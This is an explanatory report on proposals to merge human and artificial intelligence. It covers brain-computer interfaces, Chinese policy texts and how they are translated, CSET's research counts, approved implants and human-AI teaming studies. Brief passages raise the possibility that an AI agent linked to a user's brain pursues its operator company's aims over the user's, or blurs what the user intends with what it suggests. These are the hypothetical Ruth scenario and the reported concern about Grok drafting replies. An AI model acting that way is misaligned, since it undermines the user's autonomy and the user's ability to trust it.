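# Merging human and artificial intelligence: what is proposed and what it risks

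## What merging human and artificial intelligence would mean

Merging human and artificial intelligence means joining a person and an AI system in a lasting way, so that perceiving, deciding or acting depends on both. Supporters present it as a treatment for disability, or as a way for healthy people to keep up with increasingly capable machines. Most of the technical work is on brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), devices that connect the brain to a computer by recording brain signals, stimulating the brain, or both.

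A small number of people already live with such devices. Neuralink, the BCI company that Elon Musk founded in 2016, said in November 2026 that it had worked with more than 30 participants. The US Food and Drug Administration has now let it start a later-stage trial, but Silverman (2026) points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that this is not the same as approving the implant. In China, about 120 people have had an implant for over a month and still carry it, according to a count by Hong Bo of the Lingang Laboratory reported in 科技区角's *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026). These implants help people with paralysis or speech loss to move a cursor, type, speak through a synthetic voice or close a hand. People use the word "merging" to mean quite different things, and whether these implants count depends on the definition.

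### Two senses of "merge"

Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2020) translate the Chinese word 混合 as "merge" in *China AI-Brain Research*, a study of Chinese science policy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They distinguish a figurative sense of the word from a literal one. In the figurative sense, merging means making AI that works closely and comfortably with people, for example by supporting their decisions, as a diagnostic program does for a doctor. In the literal sense, it means erasing the differences between how AI and the brain operate, and between the two forms of intelligence as they interact.

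Four years later, the CSET group reworded both definitions in *Bibliometric Analysis of China's Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2024). The figurative sense became human-machine interdependence, and the literal sense became AI that reproduces features of human cognition until the distinction between the two disappears. The group traces the goal to China's 2017 national AI plan and lists three paths to the literal version: modelling the brain's circuits, training ordinary machine-learning systems until they match or exceed people, and linking brains to computers.

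This wording counts ordinary machine learning, so it would include a chatbot company that does no work on brains. Only the BCI path keeps a living person inside the system. Hannas and colleagues allow for this, writing that BCIs may support "hybrid intelligence", in which human intentions drive the combination. Chinese policy texts use that term (混合智能) for approaches ranging from keeping a person in the decision loop to connecting brains to computers.

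Silicon Valley uses the term more grandly. In *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine cover story, Vance describes "the Merge" as the moment when flesh and machine, human and artificial intelligence, become one. He applies the term to Noland Arbaugh, a quadriplegic man who in January 2024 became the first person with a Neuralink implant, and writes of AI "fused right into his brain". The implant lets Arbaugh move a cursor by thinking. That is a great improvement for someone who used to tap a screen with a stick in his mouth, but it falls far short of one joint intelligence.

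### Licklider's symbiosis

The idea is older than the policy and the companies. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist Licklider (1960) compared the partnership of humans and computers to that of the fig tree and a particular insect, which pollinates the tree and depends on it for food. He hoped that within a few years human brains and computers would be "coupled together very tightly", and that together they would think in ways no brain had managed alone.

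He set this apart from two arrangements that already existed. In one, a machine extended a person's arm or eye while the person supplied all the direction. In the other, engineers automated nearly everything and left people the jobs that had proved too hard to automate. In a symbiosis, people and computers would both contribute to the thinking. People would set goals, form hypotheses and judge results, while computers would test the models, do the calculations and draw the graphs. His evidence was a 1957 log of his own working hours, a sample of one that he admitted was inadequate. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time had gone into preparing to think by finding information, plotting graphs or converting other people's measurements into comparable form.

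The coupling of people and computers that J. C. R. Licklider proposed in 1960 did not require surgery. It relied on shared computers, better displays and a speech recogniser with a vocabulary of about 2,000 words. He suspected that the worst obstacle was language, because people instruct each other by naming a goal, whereas computers of the time needed every step spelled out. That obstacle has largely gone, because AI agents (programs that carry out a task over many steps) now accept goals in ordinary sentences.

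Licklider wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", a qualification that later enthusiasts often drop. He expected machines to eventually outdo the brain at most things, and thought of symbiosis as the stage before that, which might last 10 years or 500.

### Four routes

People who talk about merging have at least four projects in mind, and only some of them exist.

The loosest form of merger is the human-AI team, in which a person and an AI system share a task but remain separate. Licklider could already point to an early example in SAGE, the American air-defence network, whose computers suggested courses of action to their operators. He expected that the two contributions would sometimes be impossible to separate, as when the computer proposes a course the operator had already chosen by intuition. Such teams are now common, and anyone who drafts a letter with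 a chatbot is in one. But the coupling ends when the person stops using the system, so a team is a merger only figuratively.

The term "brain-inspired AI" (类脑智能) can cover nearly all AI, since artificial neural networks borrowed their basic layout from brains. In their 2020 report, Hannas and colleagues reserve the label "strong" for building accurate mathematical descriptions of brain processes and running them on a computer. In spiking neural networks, for example, artificial neurons exchange brief pulses, as living neurons do, and the timing of the pulses carries information. Such networks exist, as do chips that imitate the brain's architecture, but the group expected the brain's other features to be copied slowly and piecemeal. Success would make machines more like brains but would not connect them to people.

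A BCI connected to an AI is the route most people picture, and a prototype exists. In 2026 Neuralink engineers spent 72 hours at the home of a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles. He can no longer move or speak unaided. According to *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026), he thinks the words "Hey, Neuralink" followed by a task, and Grok, an AI agent, takes control of the computer's operating system to carry it out. The software also detects when he is trying to speak, so he no longer needs a button to start and stop. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that only one participant has tested these functions and that the company has published no detailed data on their speed, accuracy or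 reliability.

Other companies hope to achieve the same thing less invasively. Merge Labs, a start-up backed by Sam Altman of OpenAI, aims to bridge biological and artificial intelligence. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* describes the goal of AI that would interpret a user's intent and adapt to the individual, even when the brain signals are poor. The firm is at an early research stage and plans to avoid implants in brain tissue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture*.

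Gradual replacement and copying are speculation. In gradual replacement, surgeons would swap neurons one at a time for artificial parts that do the same job, until no biological tissue remained. In copying, often called mind uploading, scientists would map a brain completely and run the map as software. Philosophers argue over whether the person would survive either procedure. Hannas and colleagues included both phrases among the search terms they tried on Chinese websites, which is evidence only that people write about them.

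The nearest real work is connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring. By 2020 researchers had a complete map for a roundworm with 302 neurons and, as Hannas and colleagues reported that year, a map of some 25,000 neurons in a fly's brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, more than three million times the fly figure, with up to 50,000 connections each. Even a finished map would not be enough, because the wiring limits what a brain can do but doesn't determine what it does.

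### The parts of a brain-computer interface

Neurons communicate by short electrical pulses, and a BCI begins with electrodes that pick up the voltages these pulses produce. The electrodes can sit in three main places. In electroencephalography (EEG), they sit on the scalp in a cap, with gel between the metal and the skin. In electrocorticography (ECoG), they lie under the skull on the brain's surface. They can also go into the brain tissue itself, as Arbaugh's do. A surgeon removed a disc of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads with electrodes along them into his motor cortex, the region that controls movement.

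The voltages are tiny, so an amplifier enlarges them and a converter turns them into numbers. This produces a lot of data. One portable Chinese design from 2019 takes up to 20,000 readings a second on each of its 16 channels, at 16 bits per reading, which amounts to as much as 320,000 bits a second per channel.

A program called the decoder then turns the numbers into text, movement or commands. It is now usually a trained neural network. To train it, researchers ask the user to attempt known actions, such as moving a hand to the left, and the program adjusts itself until it can identify the attempted action from the signals. The simplest cursor decoder computes a weighted sum. It counts the pulses at each electrode over a fraction of a second, multiplies each count by a weight fixed during training, and adds the results to get the cursor's speed in each direction.

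Speech decoders work on the same principle. *Brain-computer device helps man speak*, from the US National Institutes of Health, explains that the electrodes sense activity in the motor cortex while a person tries to talk, and the device translates that activity into words. These decoders therefore detect attempts to move or speak rather than a person's thoughts in general.

Very little of the raw signal survives decoding. A healthy person with a mouse transmits about 8 to 10 bits a second on average, and several Neuralink participants have reached that range, according to company figures in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). Neuralink's device is different from the Chinese one, so the two numbers allow only a rough comparison, but they show the scale of the decoder's task, which is to extract a few bits of intention from a signal that is mostly noise.

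The output can be a cursor, text, a synthetic voice or a machine. In March 2026 China's medical regulator approved a system by the company Neuracle (博睿康) that reads brain signals and drives an air-powered glove, so that some people with spinal injuries in the neck can grasp things. According to 科技区角, it is the first invasive BCI in the world to reach the market and has had 12 commercial prescriptions so far. With any of these outputs, the user watches the result and adjusts.

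Some devices also stimulate the brain. Current through an electrode changes how nearby neurons fire, and doctors use this to suppress the symptoms of illnesses such as epilepsy, as *Applications of Endovascular Brain–Computer Interface in Patients with Alzheimer's Disease* notes. Engineers call recording and interpreting brain activity "reading", and changing it by stimulation "writing". In a closed loop, the device reads brain activity, acts on the brain or the world, then reads the result and adjusts without waiting for a command.

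### Signal quality against surgical risk

The hardest design choice is where to put the electrodes. The skull and scalp weaken the brain's signals and blur them together, as *Measuring motor intent for BCI control* explains, and an EEG cap needs refitting every day. EEG can locate activity to within roughly 10 millimetres and 50 milliseconds, according to *Preserving Motor Features by Alternative Re‐Referencing to Remove Heart Artifact*. *Chronically Stable, High‐Resolution Micro‐Electrocorticographic Brain‐Computer Interfaces for Real‐Time Motor Decoding* reports that electrodes in the brain tissue can follow a single neuron at intervals below a millisecond but cover little of the brain.

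That precision requires surgeons to open the skull and cut the membrane beneath it, with a small risk of infection and tissue damage, and the electrodes may degrade afterwards. Signals from individual neurons also drift, so the decoder needs frequent recalibration, as *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface* describes. Surface electrodes are a compromise, since they lie under the skull but leave the tissue intact. Another compromise is to thread a mesh tube with electrodes through a blood vessel until it rests beside the motor cortex, which avoids opening the skull. Current versions cover about 25 millimetres.

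A person who cannot move or speak may gain enough from an implant to accept brain surgery. A healthy person can already use a mouse at 8 to 10 bits a second, so an implant that only matches the mouse gives them no reason to have the operation. For healthy people to merge with AI through an implant, either the surgery has to become much safer or the implant has to do something that hands and eyes cannot.

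### What separates a merger from an ordinary BCI

The definition of a merger leaves a loose end. A modern decoder is itself a neural network, and the user's actions depend on it, so on a strict reading every patient with a cursor implant has merged with an AI already. Hardly anyone means that. An ordinary BCI restores a lost function and carries out the user's commands, and no part of it sets or pursues aims of its own. Five features mark the difference:

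1. The AI is general-purpose and has some initiative. It can handle tasks that nobody built it for, and it sometimes proposes or starts something before the user asks.
2. The device writes to the brain as well as reading from it.
3. Brain and AI adapt to each other over time.
4. Everyday thinking, such as remembering, planning or finding words, comes to depend on the link.
5. Healthy people use the system in large numbers.

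No device on trial or on sale has all five features. Most of them come in degrees; for example, a decoder that engineers recalibrate to its user already adapts a little. The number of healthy users describes a society rather than a device, and a single patient could have all the other features. It belongs on the list because the proposals for merging concern populations, and a technology that a few dozen patients use under medical supervision raises different questions from one that employers expect their staff to use.

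Three terms help separate those questions. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what the people it serves want or would endorse. Autonomy is a person's capacity to form and act on aims that are their own and that they could revise. Sense of agency is the experience of being the one who caused an action. One can be present without another. Someone whose assistant books exactly the train they wanted does not feel that they made the booking, but they keep their autonomy. A person could also feel entirely in charge of an action when the aim behind it came from someone or something else.

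### One user, from cursor to merger

Ruth, a hypothetical patient, is paralysed from the neck down after a spinal injury. She starts, as real patients do, with an implant for moving a cursor, and every command is her own. UCLH BRC's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant* reports that Paul, the first British recipient of a Neuralink implant, was moving a cursor this way the day after his operation in October 2025. At this point, the questions are the usual medical ones of whether the implant is safe and how often the cursor goes where she meant it to.

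Then her supplier connects a general AI agent. When she asks for a train ticket, the agent operates the browser. After some months it starts to suggest things unprompted, such as a reply to her brother or a change to tomorrow's plans. Part of this has happened. Bradford Smith, a Neuralink participant with ALS, has used Grok to help draft his replies, and Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan* reports a concern from MIT Technology Review that this blurs what Smith intends with what Grok suggests. Ruth now faces a question of alignment, which is whether the agent, when it acts on its own initiative, pursues what she would endorse or what suits the company that runs it.

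Ruth's next implant can write to her brain in a closed loop, stimulating it to raise her alertness when it detects drowsiness. This step is hypothetical, though Hannas and colleagues list alertness and emotion control among what stimulation might one day achieve. Until now the agent could only respond to Ruth's wishes, but this system can alter the state in which she forms them. That raises the question of her autonomy, and of which wishes are still her own.

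Over the following years, Ruth and the system adapt to each other. The decoder keeps retraining on her signals, and she learns, without trying, to produce signals that it reads well. Real users adapt in a similar way within minutes. According to Neuralink, as reported by Tesla Mag, participants first try to move a hand, but soon stop thinking about the hand and the cursor goes where they want. Ruth's AI also predicts what she is about to do, and her signals and its predictions together determine the action, which is known as shared control. She feels that she did it, but it is unclear how far that feeling is right. Alignment also becomes harder to define, because the AI is supposed to serve Ruth's wishes but has helped to change her.

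By now Ruth remembers appointments, compares options and finds words through the link. One Neuralink participant, a medical student, uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day, but controlling a cursor for long hours does not make a person's thinking depend on the implant. Ruth's thinking does depend on the link, so when the connection fails one afternoon, she cannot finish a plan she began that morning. It is no longer obvious where her mind stops, or whether a company that ends the service has withdrawn a product or removed part of a person.

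Finally, a version that needs no surgery goes on sale, and Ruth's colleagues, who have full use of their hands, start to buy it. Soon most of the office has one. People who never wanted a link then face the questions of whether they can still refuse it and keep their jobs, and who decides how a system behaves when it takes part in the thinking of millions.

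## What Chinese policy says and what research stands behind it

The claim that China plans to merge minds and machines rests on ten years of policy documents and, to a surprising extent, on how people translate a few words in them. Most come from the State Council, China's cabinet, or from ministries under it. Officials use them to set priorities and direct funding, so they are good evidence of what the government wants to encourage. They are weaker evidence of what anyone is building, because the drafters tend to include nearly everything. The 2017 AI plan, for example, covers quantum processors, courtrooms and orchards.

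### The texts in order

On 28 July 2016 the State Council issued its science and technology plan for 2016 to 2020. The plan included a major project for brain research but, as Hannas and colleagues point out in their 2020 report, none for AI. The State Council organized the brain project as a body and two wings. The body is the study of how the brain produces cognition. One wing is the diagnosis and treatment of brain disease, and the other consists of brain-inspired computing (类脑计算) and "brain-computer intelligence" (脑机智能), the part that covers linking brains to computers. The Chinese term for this part puts "brain" and "machine" before "intelligence" without specifying how the two should work together.

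A year later, the State Council (国务院) issued a separate plan for AI, *新一代人工智能发展规划* (New Generation AI Development Plan, 2017), which set out to bring China to a world-leading level by 2030. One of the plan's eight areas of basic research is "hybrid enhanced intelligence" (混合增强智能). Researchers were to study systems with a "human in the loop" (人在回路), meaning that a person stays part of the decision, and 人机智能共生的行为增强与脑机协同, roughly "behaviour enhancement through human-machine symbiosis, and brain-computer collaboration". The goal was hybrid intelligence that learns and thinks near or beyond the human level (接近或超过人类智能水平).

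The projects listed under hybrid intelligence sound much more ordinary than the merger that goal suggests, and none of them connects to a brain. The State Council asked for a supercomputing centre, an online teaching platform, a safety system for nuclear power stations, software to analyse industrial risks, and test facilities for cars in which a person and a computer share the driving.

The State Council's "AI Plus" (人工智能+) opinions of August 2025 are about spreading AI through the economy and public services. They reuse a phrase from 2017, 人机协同 ("human-machine collaboration"), to describe the economy and society the policy is meant to create.

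China issued a separate policy on BCIs the same year. The *Implementation Opinions on Promoting the Innovative Development of the Brain-Computer Interface Industry* (2025), issued by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and six other bodies, describes BCIs as a channel that allows "coordinated interaction between biological intelligence and machine intelligence". Its targets are typical of industrial policy. The targets for 2027 are breakthroughs in key technologies, internationally advanced electrodes and chips, a first set of standards, two or three industrial clusters, and faster adoption of products in factories, health care and consumer goods. The targets for 2030 are two or three globally influential companies and a place for China among the world leaders. CSET, which published the English translation, lists medical treatment, wearable displays and surveillance among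 the uses that the policy anticipates. The health commission and the regulator of medical products signed the policy, but no military body did.

In March 2026 the Chinese government raised the priority of BCIs again. Its new five-year plan made them a core strategic industry of the future, alongside quantum technology, 6G and nuclear fusion, according to Reuters' *China could see widespread use of brain-computer tech in 3-5 years*. Yao Dezhong, who directs the Sichuan Institute of Brain Science, told Reuters that new policies "will not change things overnight" and that he expected some products to reach practical public use in three to five years.

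In August 2026, market regulators released a joint work plan for Beijing, Tianjin and neighbouring Hebei province, Li (2026) reports in *Chinese regulators aim to accelerate integration of BCI technology with AI*, for the state-run Global Times. The regulators want to combine BCIs with AI and neuroscience. They put medical uses first, including diagnosing neurological disease, restoring movement, and sorting patients with emotional and psychiatric disorders by the level of care they need. Education, smart homes and assisted driving come later, as uses to explore.

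The newest steps concern how trials are run. China issued ethics guidelines for BCI research in 2024, and a national standard that defines the terms for BCI medical devices took effect on 1 January 2026. A State Council regulation on clinical research into new biomedical techniques followed in May. On 4 November a team from a Tianjin University laboratory completed the first registration of a non-invasive BCI study under that regulation, according to IT之家's *全新里程碑：全国首个非侵入式脑机接口项目完成 818 号令备案*. The team wants to help stroke patients walk. Its system detects the patient's intention to move, stimulates the spinal cord and drives a powered frame around the legs.

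### Four words for joining people and machines

The dispute over what this means starts with 混合, which Hannas and colleagues translate as "merge". In everyday Chinese it means to mix or blend. It is the "hybrid" in a hybrid car (混合动力汽车), where the petrol engine and the electric motor work together but remain separate parts. The 2017 plan also uses it to describe computer hardware (混合计算架构, a hybrid computing architecture), where "merged" would not fit.

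Hannas and colleagues cite the plan's phrase 人机混合智能, "human-machine hybrid intelligence", as their source for "merger". But elsewhere in the same report they quote a translation of the plan, which they had checked themselves, that renders 混合智能 as "mixed" intelligence. They also use "merge" both for combining human and machine intelligence and for combining AI research with brain science, which can happen without intervening in anyone's brain.

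Chinese has a stronger word, 融合, which means "to fuse" and whose first character can also mean "to melt". In 2017 the State Council used it freely for industries, scientific disciplines, and the military and civilian economies (军民融合, "military-civil fusion"), but not for people and machines. Its closest phrase for those was 人机协同共融, which describes people and machines "collaborating and blending" as they interpret a situation and learn to make decisions.

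The plan's most common word for how people and machines relate was 协同, which means working together in a coordinated way and implies that the two remain separate. The phrase 人机协同 (human-machine collaboration) appears eight times, twice in connection with medicine, where it refers to work with surgical robots and diagnostic software.

The remaining term, 共生 (symbiosis), is Licklider's word from 1960. It appears in the plan's line about behaviour enhancement, and Chinese scientists use it loosely. *智创未来，未来已来* (李, 2025) describes the "symbiosis and co-creation" (共生共创) of human and machine intelligence as the third great revolution in human cognition. The first came from writing and education, and the second from modern science. Both changed how people think without changing what a person is made of, so the comparison gives little support to a literal merger.

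Judging by the wording alone, the State Council asked for hybrids, collaboration and symbiosis. "Merge" is the strongest possible translation of 混合, and an English reader who sees only that word will picture something closer to 融合.

### What scientists and soldiers have said

Some Chinese scientists have gone well beyond the State Council. Hannas and colleagues reviewed 12 papers by leading figures in the field, most of them from 2016 to 2019. Three of these scientists, Zeng Yi, Liu Chenglin and Tan Tieniu, wrote that brain-inspired AI should eventually reach or surpass human intelligence (最终达到或超越人类智能水平). Huang Tiejun and two co-authors expected that within 20 years machines would have a structure close to the brain's and perform far better. These predictions are about machines and don't depend on anyone receiving an implant.

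The clearest statement of a literal merger comes from a Chinese source whom Hannas and colleagues call credible and quote in their conclusion. The source expects AI to become part of human beings and writes that "a blend of human and computer without barriers is the inevitable end". This is one person's forecast, but it shows that the literal idea has supporters in China and that the CSET group did not invent it.

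Officials tend to be vaguer. In 2023 Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science, named brain-computer intelligence (脑机智能), the term from 2016, and the milder human-machine collaboration (人机协同) as important directions for AI, according to CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*. Ming Dong, who runs the Tianjin laboratory behind the stroke study, gave Li more concrete examples. He said that a BCI could detect a user's emotional state and help a language model write more human-like text, and that a BCI for movement could use a language model's decisions to control devices more precisely. Both are closer to a merger than cursor control is, because the AI contributes text or decisions of its own.

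The most quoted sentence comes from Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi who, as director of the science and technology commission under China's top military command, predicted that "human-machine hybrid intelligence will be the highest form of future intelligence". Kania (2020), in *Minds at War*, takes this as a sign of interest at the highest levels of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) in blending human and machine intelligence, with brain-computer interfaces as one of the means. That may be right, but the sentence has the same weakness as the plan. The term would also cover a commander who plans a battle with good software, and the sentence does not mention implants.

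Kania's better evidence is the work that military institutions funded. Liu's commission had funded projects on human enhancement and military brain science. A team at the National University of Defense Technology had studied BCIs for more than 20 years and could use EEG signals to operate a robot or drive a vehicle. An action plan from Tianjin included brain-controlled unmanned systems and automatic sniper rifles. PLA writers do use the stronger term "brain-machine fusion" (脑机融合), which they discuss as a future way to command troops. Some imagine "brain networking" (脑联网), in which commanders and their units would exchange information directly between brains. Wu Haitao, a military medical researcher who believes in the idea, admits that the technology is far from mature.

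The same army also has a less dramatic vision, which seems to be the mainstream one. *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト* (飯田 2020), a Japanese analysis of PLA writings, describes an expectation that commanders and AI will make decisions together, each making up for what the other lacks. Unmanned machines would do most of the fighting, while people directed it from behind the front. Kania found disagreement over how much to delegate to AI. Some scholars warn against any autonomous decisions, while others would automate small tactical decisions but leave strategy to humans.

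In March 2026 defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin said that people must stay in charge of military AI, according to 国防部's *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*. He was answering a question about the American armed forces and criticised them in his reply, so his words are weak evidence about the PLA's own programmes.

### The literal and the modest reading

Someone who believes China is planning a merger can point to a consistent direction in its policy. National plans have included linking brains and computers since 2016, first as a research topic, then as a branch of AI theory, and now as an industry with deadlines. In 2017 the State Council wanted hybrid intelligence to match or exceed human intelligence, which is more than safer driving requires. A senior general called hybrid intelligence the highest form of intelligence, and his commission funded work on human enhancement. In 2026 regulators set out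 to combine BCIs with AI. On this view, policy language is always vague, so it makes more sense to judge the plans by the direction of these steps.

The texts support the modest reading. In the 2017 plan, only one use of the character for "brain" (脑), in 脑机协同, is about connecting a brain to a machine. Hannas and colleagues count 27 uses of the character and take them as a sign of how much the brain matters in the plan, but 20 are in 类脑 ("brain-like"), which describes computers, and one is in 驾驶脑 ("driving brain"), which steers a car. The normal term for a brain-computer interface (脑机接口) does not occur, though a national plan to merge minds with machines would probably mention the device that does it.

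The ministries set dated targets for electrodes, chips, standards, clusters and companies, but none for how fast a healthy person should be able to exchange information with an AI or how many healthy people should have a link.

The modest reading better describes what the State Council wrote. The literal reading describes what some scientists and military writers hope for, and nothing in the plans stops them from trying. The CSET group goes further than either reading. In their 2024 study, Hannas and colleagues write that the 2017 plan "announced" the goal of merging human and machine intelligence, and that their analysis of papers and patents "indicates China embraces this goal and has realistic pathways to achieve it". These claims depend on two inferences, one from "hybrid" to "merger" and the other from what researchers publish to what their country wants.

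### The researchers and what 49 of them said

In 2020 Hannas and colleagues mapped 30 Chinese institutions working on brain-inspired AI, brain mapping or BCIs. Their average founding year was 2013. One Shanghai centre had set up an innovation park with a budget of $1.5 billion. The Chinese Academy of Sciences had budgeted 600 million yuan (about $84 million) over ten years to map how brain regions work together, but the American neuroscientist Christof Koch told Hannas's group that the project had so far brought only modest scientific insights.

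The government's enthusiasm did not always change what researchers did. Jennifer Wang, a neuroscientist who assessed the programme for the 2020 report, wrote that provincial institutes were happy to take the new money in 2016 and "continue doing the research they had already been doing". She also described a core of committed scientists, mainly in Beijing and Shanghai. The group's figures for Chinese-language papers are consistent with her account. Papers on brain-inspired AI rose from 8 in 2010 to 58 in 2015, before the big plans, and then to 112 in 2019. Papers on BCIs fell from 78 to 67 in 2016, then rose to 112 by 2019.

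Between January and March 2020, the group also sent an anonymous online questionnaire to 842 Chinese scientists, of whom 390 specialised in brain-inspired AI and 452 worked more generally in AI or neuroscience. Only 49 (5.8 per cent) completed it. Reminders went out during the Chinese New Year holiday and the COVID-19 outbreak.

Of those 49 people, 74 per cent thought brain-inspired AI would lead to artificial general intelligence, which the questionnaire defined as intelligence equal to a human's or better. Most of those who expected this thought it was more than ten years away. Ninety-six per cent of all 49 wanted international structures and agreements to keep the next generation of AI safe.

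The percentage makes this result look more solid than it is, because the 74 per cent are only 36 people. The true share among the 842 would be 4 per cent if everyone who didn't reply disagreed with those 36, and 98 per cent if they all agreed. It is surely somewhere in between, but we can't narrow the range without an assumption about why so few people answered.

The people who answered may have differed from the rest, since nearly all of them worked regularly with foreign scholars and 86 per cent had studied or worked abroad. Such people are probably more willing to fill in a questionnaire from an American university and more likely to favour international agreements. That makes the 96 per cent less impressive, although 47 out of 49 is still a striking level of agreement. The respondents' view of China as a whole was less reassuring, with a third of the specialists saying that there was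 no concern about AI safety there, compared with 12 per cent of the generalists.

A more basic problem is that none of the survey results Hannas and colleagues report are about joining people to machines. A scientist can expect brain-like computers to match human intelligence without being interested in connecting one to a person.

### How CSET counted 663 papers

The 2024 study is more relevant because it is about BCIs. Hannas and colleagues looked for Chinese research that could lead to cognitive enhancement in healthy people. They first searched for "brain-computer interface", in Chinese and English, among papers from 2020 to 2022 with a China-affiliated author, and got 1,562 results. Two experts then independently judged whether each paper showed "current or potential use of BCI for cognitive enhancement beyond restoring lost functionality".

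The two experts agreed on only 106 papers, or about 7 per cent of the total. The rest of the final set came from elsewhere:

| Step | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from the first search that both experts judged relevant | +106 | 106 |
| Papers that the group had gathered separately | +35 | 141 |
| Papers found through co-authors (473 found, 370 kept) | +370 | 511 |
| Papers found through further co-authors and cited works (244 found, 173 kept) | +173 | 684 |
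| Chinese-language papers by the 30 most prominent authors | +25 | 709 |
| Papers that the experts removed in a final review | −46 | 663 |

A separate search for patents gave 346 records, and the experts kept 114.

Most of the 663 papers on enhancement were not in the first search, so they cannot be counted as 42 per cent of the 1,562 Chinese BCI papers. The group started with a few relevant papers and looked for others by the same authors. This is a good way to find the people in a field, and it let the group identify Tianjin University as the leading institution, with 95 papers by first authors there, but it cannot show how common such research is. The group also loosened its standard. In the first round both experts had to agree that a paper was relevant, but in the second the group kept 109 papers that only one of them considered relevant.

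The word "potential" is a bigger problem. Suppose a team builds a headset to detect when a person's attention wanders. It could help stroke patients, or monitor pupils or pilots. A paper on the headset would pass the test whichever use the team intended, because the experts were judging what the technology could do, not why the team built it. Much of the work behind augmentation started in medicine, as Hannas and colleagues say, and they kept medical research in for that reason. The stroke study comes from Tianjin University, which is at the top of their list.

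So a count of relevant papers shows capability, but showing intent would require something like grant applications, project targets or the researchers' own statements of purpose. A comparison with American papers would also help. The same two experts would presumably find plenty that met the same test, and few people would conclude that the United States has a plan to merge its citizens with computers. The study also reveals little about the army because it excludes military applications by design, though the National University of Defense Technology accounts for 24 of the papers.

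At one point the group describes the collection more carefully than in the summary, as research "judged to be consistent with the goal" of augmented cognition, and its method supports that claim.

### What has reached patients

In 2020 Wang knew of few Chinese studies that had implanted BCIs in people. By 2026 China had become the first country to approve an implanted BCI for sale.

That device is NEO, the Neuracle system with the air-powered glove. Neuracle developed it with Tsinghua University, and the regulator cleared it in March 2026. Surgeons set the coin-sized implant into the skull and place eight electrodes over one side of the brain, outside the dura mater, the tough membrane that covers the brain. NEO does not touch brain tissue, according to People's Daily's *China approves world's first implantable brain-computer interface for medical use*, although some Chinese reports call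 it invasive. The patient controls the glove by imagining a hand movement.

The evidence behind the approval is encouraging but limited. Qubit's *Kína engedélyezte a világ első, bénulás kezelésére alkalmas agyi implantátum klinikai használatát* (2026), which draws on a report in the journal Nature, reports that 32 people had received the implant by March 2026. With the glove, all of them could grasp objects they could not grasp before. The researchers had 18 months of safety data. Avinash Singh, a BCI researcher in Sydney, considered the number of participants very low. Also in March 2026, China's health insurance authority gave the device a billing code.

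Other systems are still in trials. Reuters reported that more than ten trials were active in March 2026, about as many as in the United States, and that scientists planned to enrol over 50 patients during the year. Beinao No. 1, whose electrodes lie on the brain's surface, had been implanted in 16 people by June 2026, with 36 planned for the whole year. One of the 16 had had the implant for more than 12 months. Its developers hope to start pilots in leading hospitals across the country in 2027, according to Global Times' *China's Beinao No. 1 BCI system completes 16 implantations*.

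In May 2026 Beijing Tiantan Hospital began leading China's first multicenter trial of a fully implanted brain-computer interface (BCI). The device has 128 channels, a wireless link and a battery that charges through the skin (Zhang, 2026, *China launches multicenter trial of implantable brain-computer interface system*). More than 3,000 patients have booked an assessment at the hospital's BCI clinic, according to People's Daily's *Brain-computer interface technology sees broader application, benefiting patients*, but the clinic's doctors still treat the operation as experimental and choose participants cautiously.

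In July 2026 the Shanghai company StairMed presented three people with severe paralysis who have gone back to work, using electrodes in their brain tissue to control a cursor. One handles orders for an online shop, and the other two label videos of what customers take from vending machines. The company reports a rate of 380 bits a minute, or 6.3 bits a second, while a healthy person with a mouse manages 8 to 10. It still claims, in Global Times' *China's implantable BCI tech helps quadriplegic patients return to work*, that such patients match or even beat able-bodied people using their hands.

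All of these implants are medical. The people who have them live with paralysis, the effects of a stroke or ALS. IT之家's *让渐冻症患者“开口说话”，我国首例无线侵入式汉语脑机接口临床试验成功开展* (2026) describes the ALS case, a speech trial. Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of the industry ministry, told Global Times that BCIs are at an early stage and for now serve people with disabilities.

Healthy people in China are more likely to encounter the technology as a headset. Kania mentions a Chinese company that sells EEG products for training attention and memory and has worked with military medical researchers. The industrial uses in the regional plan of August 2026 are brain-controlled robots, precise work alongside machines, simulated training, and the monitoring of workers' vital signs. Monitoring is probably the easiest to introduce, because workers don't have to learn to control anything. It would also give employers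 information about workers' bodies without improving the workers' own abilities, which is far from what either Licklider or General Liu had in mind.

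## Experiments on people working with AI without implants

The case for hybrid intelligence rests on a claim about performance, which researchers can test without surgery. Zheng Nanning's group at Xi'an Jiaotong University has turned the idea into a research framework called "hybrid-augmented intelligence". *Human–Machine Hybrid Augmented Intelligence* (2026), a chapter from that university and Zhejiang University, defines it as bringing human intelligence into a machine to form a collaborative system "stronger than human or machine alone". Many people already work with AI through a screen. If they do no better than the AI alone, an implant would have to improve their joint performance a lot to support the claim.

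The framework has two designs. In the human-in-the-loop design, a person might check the system's answers or take over when its confidence is low. In the brain-inspired design, engineers build features of human cognition into the software, which can then run without a person. Only the human-in-the-loop design tests the claim, because the brain-inspired design involves no human contribution to measure.

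In the Chinese review *Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) sort human-AI systems by who leads. People lead when a task is open-ended and very uncertain. The machine leads when there is less uncertainty, using an automated process with a built-in model of human cognition. The two decide as equals when each is strong where the other is weak. The reviewers expect more accurate and more traceable decisions in military operations, medicine and driving, though they admit that the field is at an early stage. Their scheme also requires someone to know in advance what people and the machine each do better.

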